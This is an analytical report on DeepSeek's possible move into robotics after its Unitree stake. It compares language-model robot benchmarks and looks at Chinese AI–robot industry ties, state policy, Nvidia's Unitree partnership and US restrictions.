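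Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) combined Astra, a language model, with π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence. Astra corrected the target and prepared the grasp, then π0.5 took over. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts at selected tasks from RoboDojo, a robot benchmark. When Astra controlled a robot hand directly, it struggled to coordinate the fingers.

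Galbot sells robot models, so it has a commercial interest in finding that language models need them. But *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) gives a similar summary of another team's RoboDojo results, describing Astra as strong on meaning but limited in precise control.

### Where the figures of 95% and 40% come from

In October, Chinese articles about DeepSeek's investments cited a robot test in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 95% of the time. A summary that Huxiu (虎嗅) placed above an article by Xiaofanzhuo (小饭桌) gave DeepSeek's success rate as 40%, but DeepSeek was not part of the comparison. The article itself attributes that figure to Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, and Huxiu elsewhere mentions only a "comparison model".

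The figures come from RoboCurve, a start-up that measures how well AI and robots do practical tasks. RoboCurve connected the models to a pair of real robot arms. At each step, the model received three camera images and the state of the arms, and returned a position, an angle and a gripper setting for each hand. Conventional software converted these into joint movements.

The task was to put a red block into a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and Fable 5.1 in eight. With so few attempts, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%, and Fable 5.1's from 19% to 64%. Astra was therefore almost certainly better at this task.

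RoboCurve also tested Astra on fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot. Astra succeeded in only two of 20 attempts. It often found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it to the right place, but failed to push it in. 机器之心 attributes this to small errors of position and angle, which do not matter when releasing an object over a bowl but stop a piece from entering a slot.

If Liang reconsidered robotics because of this test, he was reacting to a rival's strong result on an easy task. The test doesn't measure how far behind DeepSeek is.

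### Why the scores are not comparable

Other tests produced very different figures, even for the same model. XDOF, a robot infrastructure supplier, runs the Ember-0 benchmark on real two-armed robots. It has 16 tasks, each with 30 attempts, and people check the recordings for failed grasps and collisions. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before on this benchmark. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

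The highest score comes from a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, in which a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts. Google DeepMind reported the test in November, when it announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines many robot benchmarks into one index, also gives a result from RoboDojo-RC, the real-robot version of RoboDojo.

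| Test | Robot | Work | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCurve | Two real arms | Block into bowl | GPT-6 Astra | 95% |
| RoboCurve | Two real arms | Puzzle piece into slot | GPT-6 Astra | 10% |
| Ember-0 | Real two-armed robots | 16 tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 19.6% |
| Ember-0 | Real two-armed robots | 16 tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% |
| Artificial Analysis | Simulated G1 | 10 tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% |
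| RoboDojo-RC | Real robots | Hardest tasks | Best language model | About 10% |
| Google DeepMind | Real humanoid | Packing car parts | Gemini Robotics models | 96% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 95%, 10% and 19.6% in three tests within about a month, and RoboCurve and XDOF both used YAM robot arms. The choice of task therefore affects scores more than most differences between models do. Google's model scored 96% on one kind of factory job and OpenAI's scored 61% on ten varied tasks, but this does not show that Google's is better, because neither model took the other's test.

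The standard of success also differs. A 96% success rate is excellent in a laboratory test, but on a production line it means that one part in 25 goes wrong and someone may have to fix it. Artificial Analysis counts an attempt as a success only if the robot finishes the whole task, but its headline score also gives credit for partial progress, so the same model has both 61 successes and a score of 71.0.

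Time is the other large difference. On RoboDojo-RC, the best language model took about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens for each of the hardest tasks it completed. That is acceptable in a benchmark but not in a factory. Simulations can also pause while a model computes, and they leave out some of the friction, wear and faulty readings that affect real machines.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable. On the same 16 tasks in Ember-0, Astra's success rate more than doubled in two months. Playground found similar progress across benchmarks. By its ratings, the leading model's odds of outscoring a given rival rose more than ninefold in three months. For precise work they rose 21-fold, after a year with no measurable progress. Language models held the first two places in its index in late November, ahead of every specialised robot model.

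### DeepSeek's reasoning and coding

DeepSeek is best known for reasoning, which is a bottleneck in robotics because a robot must choose sensible steps before it can carry them out. Coding skill also helps, because many language models control robots by writing programs. In an Anthropic experiment described by AI Beat (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog to complete four tasks in less than ten minutes. The fastest human team needed about three hours, even with help from an older Claude model.

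Playground compared 21 language models' scores on 13 coding benchmarks with how well they controlled robots. The better coders were usually better at controlling robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. DeepSeek's models code well, so on this evidence they should have some ability with robots even if DeepSeek has never trained them for it.

The very best models rated higher than their coding scores predicted, GPT-6.2 Astra by 382 points and Fable 5.2 by 190. Playground believes their developers trained them specifically for robots, but says its public results cannot confirm this. 虎嗅 relayed an industry source's claim that OpenAI was training a separate robot model, which would fit that explanation.

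Better coding alone may add little to a model's skill with robots, judging by Google's recent models. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a given rival by about 1.5. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose less, from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317 points, which multiplies those odds by about six.

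Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, also rated about as well as its coding scores predicted. DeepSeek resembles Moonshot more than it resembles OpenAI, which has its own robotics team. Without training for robots, a DeepSeek model would probably also rate about as well as its coding scores predicted.

### Its savings in computing and memory

V4's savings come from a more efficient form of attention, the operation that relates each new token to earlier ones. A model has to store temporary data about those earlier tokens, so a long input takes up a lot of memory.

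Long inputs are useful for robots because they let a model keep a record of what it has tried. In the RoboColiseum tests, Astra fitted a block into a box in all four layouts when it had that record, but in only two after the testers removed it. In both failures it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful movement. 机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026) describes RoboICL, a method that relies even more on long inputs. It gives an unchanged Astra a few demonstrations and a running history of its own actions, instead of training a new robot model for each task.

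Such records are expensive to produce. Galbot's team used 1.132 billion tokens for 50 attempts in which Astra controlled the robot directly, or about 22.6 million per attempt. Sharing control with π0.5 cut this to about 12.5 million. DeepSeek's methods could make this kind of control considerably cheaper, so its experience is relevant to a problem robot developers have.

The methods help less with a small model that runs on board a robot. V4-Pro's published savings apply to an input of a million tokens, while a model that receives one instruction and a few recent images has a much shorter input. More efficient attention also doesn't reduce the number of parameters, which have to fit in the robot's memory. π0.5 ran out of memory on an 8-gigabyte robot computer until Multiverse Computing shrank the model by 60%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*.

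A robot could instead call a large model over the internet. But Williams notes that it would probably still need a small model on board in case the connection failed.

### Its training infrastructure

DeepSeek's clusters and training software are useful for almost any large model, including a vision-language-action model. 何 also mentions DeepSeek's experience with low-level operators, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. Faster operators could shorten training runs and might help a finished model respond sooner.

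DeepSeek's experience with reinforcement learning carries over less easily. DeepSeek trained its reasoning models partly on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check thousands of answers quickly. A robot arm must make each attempt in real time, something has to judge the result, and often a person has to put the objects back. Physical Intelligence found that its general model could easily pick up a screwdriver but needed further trial-and-error training on the task to align it quickly and accurately with a tiny screw.

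Good infrastructure also cannot replace recordings of robots at work. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says a model typically needs hundreds of demonstrations of a task. He had expected tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone by adding more demonstrations.

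This account suggests that data can make up for some missing hardware, but it comes from one visitor and does not measure how much each extra hour of data helps. RoboICL suggests instead that a strong enough general model may need only a few examples of a new task. If that approach keeps improving, DeepSeek's lack of robot data will matter less and the quality of its general models more.

### Its vision research

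A robot has to work from camera images, and DeepSeek's main models are weakest at handling them. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports the data company Toloka's comparison of several ways of controlling a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test when it chose from ready-made movements using only text descriptions, and in 90% of attempts at a harder test when it used camera images and controlled the movements more directly. Images do not explain the whole difference, because the method of control also changed, but a text-only model could not have used the better method.

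DeepSeek has published several models that handle images. DeepSeek-VL2 answers questions about pictures, Janus-Pro can both interpret and generate them, and DeepSeek-OCR reads text from images of pages. These would help a robot recognise a cup or read a label, but they do not by themselves enable it to work out how far away the cup is, where to grip it or how to move its hand there.

鞭牛士's *DeepSeek投资宇树科技1.4亿元* (2026) reports that as of August 2026 DeepSeek had not built this work into its main commercial models. It relays Reuters' assessment that the company was strong in language but not in combined text and vision. 何 reports that Liang ruled out multimodal work at a meeting with investors in May, but in the unconfirmed transcript of that meeting he says later versions of V4 will include it. It is therefore uncertain whether DeepSeek's newest models accept images.

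DeepSeek has people who could do the work. Xie Zhenda and at least one other DeepSeek researcher, Wei Yixuan, helped develop the second version of Swin Transformer. But the V4 technical report, published in April, marked ten of its nearly 300 contributors as having left. According to 小饭桌, they included specialists in multimodal models and in reading text from images.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, the Financial Times reported in December that DeepSeek and Moonshot were now competing with Google DeepMind to build "brains" for humanoids. A natural first step for DeepSeek would be an open-weight version of V4 that accepts images. Unitree or Winverse could then train it further on robot demonstrations and shrink it enough to run on a robot.

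## How closely Chinese AI developers and robot makers are tied

DeepSeek was one of several Chinese language-model developers that took an interest in robots in 2026. In December, 程 concluded from their investments and job advertisements that the physical world was becoming their next area of competition. If Chinese AI developers and robot makers are joining forces, DeepSeek's small purchase could matter as part of a national trend.

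The evidence for such a trend mixes four kinds of tie, which commit a company to very different degrees. An AI developer can own shares in a robot maker, build robot models itself, agree to supply or work with a robot company, or hire people who understand robots.

### Shareholdings

Large Chinese technology companies owned part of Unitree before DeepSeek did. Unitree's prospectus (宇树科技) lists three Meituan investment vehicles among the company's shareholders. *DeepSeek-backed Chinese Unitree Launches Subscription for IPO* (Lee, 2026) puts Meituan's holding at 9.65% and that of the venture capital firm HongShan at 7.12%. Meituan's stake is about 40 times as large as DeepSeek's and was worth more than 5 billion yuan at the offer price.

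The prospectus also lists Tencent Technology (Shanghai) and Hangzhou Haoyue, an Alibaba company, as shareholders. Tencent and Alibaba develop large language models, and Meituan, also a shareholder, released its first in 2025. DeepSeek was therefore at least the fourth developer of such models to own Unitree shares.

The same companies have also invested in Unitree's competitors. Tencent led a funding round for AgiBot in March 2025. Six months later, Alibaba's cloud division led a round for X Square Robot (自变量机器人), a Shenzhen company that develops robot models. Meituan reportedly agreed in October 2026 to back Winverse alongside DeepSeek. An investor with stakes in several rivals expects the industry to grow, but has little reason to give any one of them exclusive use of its technology.

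Tencent connects DeepSeek and Unitree more directly. It put 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's 2026 funding rounds and also owns Unitree shares. CATL, another large investor in DeepSeek, led a funding round for the robot maker Galbot in June 2025. Shared shareholders can introduce companies to each other, but Tencent could not make DeepSeek and Unitree cooperate, because Wang controls most of Unitree's votes and Tencent received no votes for its investment in DeepSeek's first round.

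### Robot models built inside technology companies

A technology company that trains its own robot model has a much closer tie to robotics, because it has to collect robot data, employ specialists and test the results on machines. Several Chinese companies were doing this before DeepSeek bought its shares:

- **ByteDance** presented GR-3, a vision-language-action model, in July 2025, together with a two-armed robot on wheels that its researchers had designed.
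- **Alibaba** set up a robotics and embodied AI team in October 2025 within the group that develops its Qwen language models.
- **Ant Group**, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, released LingBot-VLA in January 2026 through its robotics subsidiary.
- **Xiaomi**, which makes phones and cars and has built humanoid prototypes, released Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in February 2026.

These projects are the best evidence that Chinese work on language models and robots is merging. ByteDance and Ant both took versions of Qwen that could process images and text and trained them further on robot data.

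They are weak evidence of an alliance between AI developers and robot makers, though, because each company is trying to build technology that Unitree also wants to own. Alibaba, for example, owns shares in Unitree but could also compete with its UnifoLM models.

### Supply and research

Robot makers were using Chinese language models well before DeepSeek signed its memorandum. In March 2025 UBTech, a competitor of Unitree, said it had used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to develop software that coordinated several humanoid robots in a car factory. R1 is an open-weight model, so UBTech could use it without having DeepSeek as a shareholder.

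Unitree similarly built UnifoLM-VLA-0, its vision-language-action model, on an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba that handles images. At the start of 2026, then, Alibaba was Unitree's most important known source of technology among Chinese language-model developers.

Commercial agreements can be more specific than DeepSeek's memorandum with Unitree. According to Xinhua, the robot maker Galaxea AI has partnered with the online retailer JD.com to sort goods and stack shelves in warehouses. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, visitors could order items with their phones and watch a wheeled Galaxea robot pick, pack and label them. JD.com can judge whether the robots do the job it needs done. The memorandum's public terms include no comparable task.

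### Recruitment

Hiring is the easiest tie to form or drop. 程 found that the language-model developer MiniMax had advertised for an algorithm engineer to work on large models for embodied AI. Moonshot was also reportedly recruiting in the field, and DeepSeek's two advertisements appeared around the same time.

Three developers looked for similar staff within months of each other, which suggests a shared change of direction, perhaps because language models had just begun to do well in robot tests. The recruitment is weak evidence about their relations with robot makers, because a developer might hire roboticists either to work with Unitree or to manage without such partners.

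### DeepSeek's place among them

Other Chinese technology companies have gone further than DeepSeek in each of the four ways.

| Kind of tie | A stronger example | DeepSeek in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholding | Meituan, 9.65% of Unitree | 0.23% of Unitree |
| Robot model built in-house | ByteDance's GR-3 | None announced |
| Supply or research | JD.com, which uses robots for warehouse work | Memorandum with no named project |
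| Recruitment | MiniMax, a post for embodied AI | Two posts that include embodied AI among other fields |

DeepSeek's reported stakes in start-ups would place it higher in the first row, since it is reportedly leading Winverse's funding round. Apart from these stakes, it started late and has committed little.

Chinese AI developers and robot makers are becoming more closely tied, but this looks more like ordinary competition than a coordinated merger of the two industries. Investors back rival robot makers, technology companies build models that compete with those of firms they partly own, and robot makers use whichever open-weight model suits them. The preference clause in DeepSeek's memorandum leaves both DeepSeek and Unitree free to join that competition.

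### The state's part

The Chinese state has a larger financial interest in Unitree than DeepSeek does. The national social security fund, a reserve for future pensions, bought shares in the strategic placement, as did companies belonging to China National Petroleum, China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom. Together they paid about 549 million yuan, 45% of the money raised in the placement, for 0.9% of Unitree.

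Unitree had already received other public money. The shareholders listed by 宇树科技 include a fund linked to the state-owned operator China Mobile, the China Internet Investment Fund and a Beijing fund for the robot industry.

State-backed investors reportedly supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, which would be about 28 billion yuan, roughly fifty times what the four state investors paid for shares in Unitree's placement. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese AI developers sustain heavy losses. DeepSeek only partly fits this description, because other investors supplied nearly three quarters of the second round.

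State shareholders in both companies could encourage them to work together, but the published terms don't give those shareholders a say in the memorandum.

The exchange's listing committee approved Unitree's application in a record 73 days. The speed is partly explained by procedure, though some readers might take it as a sign of political favour. According to China Daily, Unitree first went through the STAR Market's pre-review mechanism, which lets certain technology companies show the exchange their documents and answer its questions in private before they apply publicly. The 73 days therefore leave out some of the work. More than four months passed between the end of Unitree's tutoring and the acceptance of its application.

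The mechanism is itself a form of support, because regulators created it for technology companies they consider important. The committee approved Unitree two months before DeepSeek's name appeared among the investors, so DeepSeek's participation probably did not speed up the approval.

**National policy.** The government mentioned embodied AI in its annual work report for the first time in 2025. According to Xinhua, the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 names embodied AI as an industry of the future and calls for ways to increase funding and share the risks. China Daily reports that the science minister, Yin Hejun, expects robotics, AI products and innovative drugs to become new pillars of the economy.

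In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. Li said the country had more than 150 companies making them. More than half were start-ups or had come from other industries. Li cautioned that too many nearly identical robots could squeeze out research, and said the government would improve the rules for entering and leaving the market.

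Sales figures at the time support this concern. Xinhua reports that more than 140 Chinese makers shipped a total of 14,400 humanoids in a year. If that figure is for 2025, when Unitree shipped over 5,500, the others averaged about 64 robots each. Few companies could pay for a factory and a research team from such sales.

Demand has since grown quickly. Xinhua puts global shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100 robots, more than 97% of them from China, so Chinese makers shipped more in those six months than in all of the earlier year. Many of the robots may still have gone to laboratories, rental firms and shows. In August, another 46 robotics-related companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, and they will need customers with more lasting work for the robots.

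Government policy therefore gives AI developers good reason to invest in robots, but the warnings also apply to DeepSeek. It owns shares in the largest maker, which is more likely than most to survive if weaker companies fail. A price war among the survivors could still reduce the value of those shares before DeepSeek can sell them.

### What the deal shows about Chinese finance

DIGITIMES's *What the DeepSeek-Unitree tie-up reveals about China's hard-tech financing* (10 August 2026) presented the purchase as a sign of how China pays for "hard technology", fields such as chips and robots in which companies need years of research and expensive equipment before they make much money. It stressed that DeepSeek itself had bought the shares, not Liang personally or one of his funds.

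The offering rules let an established business help finance a younger one and describe the purchase as industrial strategy. DeepSeek had just raised money from Tencent, CATL and a state-backed fund, and it invested a little of that money in Unitree. Unitree will spend much of its proceeds on research. The government favours both companies' industries.

The other buyers also suggest that DeepSeek's stake is weak evidence of close ties between AI developers and robot makers. China National Petroleum's investment arm qualified on the same grounds as DeepSeek, and its purchase is not taken as a sign that oil companies have close ties to robot makers. DeepSeek's purchase might have attracted no more comment than the oil company's if DeepSeek were less famous.

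But Unitree hardly needed DeepSeek's money, which made up 2.3% of the roughly 6.1 billion yuan it raised. Thousands of other buyers would gladly have taken the shares DeepSeek bought. The financing argument also doesn't account for DeepSeek's three-year lock-up or its later interest in robotics start-ups. The commentary's point about who bought the shares needs qualifying, because Liang's trading firms bought some too.

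Financial motives explain the form of the August deal well, including why there was a memorandum and why the outside holdings were similar in size. They explain less well why DeepSeek wanted Unitree in particular, and they explain very little of what DeepSeek did in the autumn.

### Nvidia's place in Unitree's robots

Unitree's ties to the American chipmaker Nvidia make it an unlikely centre for a closed Chinese system of robots and AI models. On 1 June 2026 Nvidia announced a reference robot, a standard design that research groups can buy and build on, with Unitree's H2 Plus humanoid as its body. China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026) notes that the exchange's listing committee approved Unitree's offering on the same day.

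NVIDIA (2026) divides the robot into a "body" and a "brain". Unitree provides the frame, which is nearly six feet tall and has 31 independently moving joints, and the Singaporean company Sharpa provides the five-fingered hands. NVIDIA provides the onboard computer, the software and its GR00T robot models. Unitree will sell the complete machine, with the first due in late 2026.

Nvidia thus supplies the part of the robot where Unitree is weakest and DeepSeek might help. Its agreement is also much more concrete than DeepSeek's, with a specific product, a list of components, a planned release date and named users. The users include Stanford University, the University of California San Diego and the research institute Ai2 in the United States, and ETH Zurich in Switzerland. Nvidia also plans to support Unitree's smaller G1 humanoid.

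The arrangement is for research, and Nvidia says that laboratories keep control of their robot data, training data and logs. Unitree gains customers and a place in a widely used set of tools, but not necessarily the data. Using Nvidia's software does not prevent Unitree from working with DeepSeek, since a laboratory could run a different model on the same robot.

*Balancing robot brawn with robot brains* (闫, 2026), a commentary in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, called the partnership a wake-up call for the technology industry. From that point of view, DeepSeek's memorandum two months later gave Unitree a Chinese AI partner as well as an American one. Neither DeepSeek nor Unitree has said that it signed the memorandum to reduce Unitree's dependence on Nvidia.

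Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reports that the designs of Unitree's most successful four-legged robots drew on research funded by the US Army, citing three leading researchers from the project and a former US defence technology official. One of them, Gavin Kenneally, formerly of the University of Pennsylvania, said the Army-funded project had in effect become the first Unitree robot to sell in any quantity.

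### American customers and American rules

The United States is still a substantial market for Unitree. The company's updated prospectus puts the American share of its revenue at 18.39% in 2023, 19.54% in 2024 and 13.30% in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). Although the share fell in 2025, American sales rose from about 77 million yuan to about 226 million, because Unitree's total revenue more than quadrupled. American sales made up nearly a third of its sales outside China that year.

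American restrictions now threaten that business. They apply to the two companies in different ways.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree, Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies that it says support the Chinese military, as Stan (2026) reported in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. The list then had 188 names. From 30 June the Pentagon could no longer award contracts directly to listed companies, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Private customers could still buy Unitree's robots.

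The Pentagon added Tencent, an investor in both DeepSeek and Unitree, to its list of Chinese military companies a year before it added Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Unitree, according to *Пентагон заявляє, що Alibaba, Baidu, BYD та Unitree підтримують китайську армію* (Сизов, 2026). Alibaba and Baidu both denied being military companies. Martina reports that Chinese state television has shown a Unitree robot carrying a weapon on an exercise with soldiers. The footage shows how the army used the robot, but does not establish that Unitree armed it or designed it for combat.

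A rule from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates devices that use radio signals, has a greater effect on sales. On 28 July the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) put advanced robots made outside the United States on a list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list cannot get the FCC authorization required for sale unless the Pentagon grants an exception. The government was concerned that an attacker could take control of a networked robot, that robots could collect data on Americans, and that the country could become dependent on foreign suppliers.

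Unitree can still sell models the FCC has already authorized. Ma lists the G1, H2 and R1 humanoids among them, but not the H2 Plus. If the FCC treats the H2 Plus as a new model, the American laboratories Nvidia named may need an exception to buy it. The rule could therefore do more to separate Unitree from its American partners than anything in the DeepSeek memorandum.

The rule covers every foreign country, but Ma cites a Reuters report that officials expected to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. China's commerce ministry called the measures discriminatory and threatened to retaliate. In July, members of both parties in Congress were pushing a separate bill to keep Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026).

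American restrictions on DeepSeek have mostly concerned government use of its models. Texas, New York and other states banned its app from official devices in early 2025. The federal government came close to a much broader measure in 2026. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that officials had considered adding the company to the Entity List, which would have required American suppliers to get a licence to export technology to it. The White House held back to avoid raising tensions with China before a meeting between the two countries' presidents.

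In July the US government was also considering controls on the use of Chinese open-source models, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here’s why* (2026). Such controls would be harder to enforce than a ban on robots, because a company can download a model, alter it and put it in another product under a new name. The House Homeland Security Committee made this point in November and cited public reports that an attacker had broken into South Korean banks with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

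American officials do not appear to have cited DeepSeek's Unitree stake as a reason to restrict either company. The Pentagon's listing and the FCC rule both came before Unitree disclosed its investors on 6 August, so they cannot have been responses to the stake. The House report came afterwards, but its five findings all concern AI models.

The stake would also make no difference under the current FCC rule, because the FCC identifies the robots by where they are made, regardless of the manufacturer. Ownership would matter more if DeepSeek's models started running on Unitree's robots. A robot that gathers data in an American building and runs a Chinese model would combine two risks that officials have so far treated separately.

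### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The leading American AI laboratories have closer ties to robotics than DeepSeek does. Google DeepMind trains its own robot models, the Gemini Robotics series, and relies largely on other companies for the robots' bodies. Google invested in the Texan humanoid maker Apptronik in February 2025, after Google DeepMind agreed to work with it. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics announced that they would put Gemini Robotics models into the Atlas humanoid.

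Google DeepMind's arrangement with Apptronik is the nearest American equivalent to DeepSeek's with Unitree, because Google DeepMind's parent company bought shares in the robot maker and the two sides agreed to cooperate. But DeepSeek had no robot model or known robotics team when it bought its shares, whereas Google DeepMind already had robot specialists and was about to release its first Gemini Robotics model.

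OpenAI has moved towards doing more robotics work itself. It began to rebuild its robotics team in 2024 and was advertising for robot hardware engineers by January 2025, a month before Figure ended their partnership. It has since expanded the project. Its general models lead several of the robot tests that researchers ran in late 2026, so they can compete with specialised robot models even before OpenAI releases a robot.

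These American arrangements also cross national borders. Boston Dynamics belongs to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, and Google DeepMind is based in London. AI developers in both China and the United States are looking for robot bodies, and Unitree has so far been willing both to supply Nvidia's customers and to work with DeepSeek.
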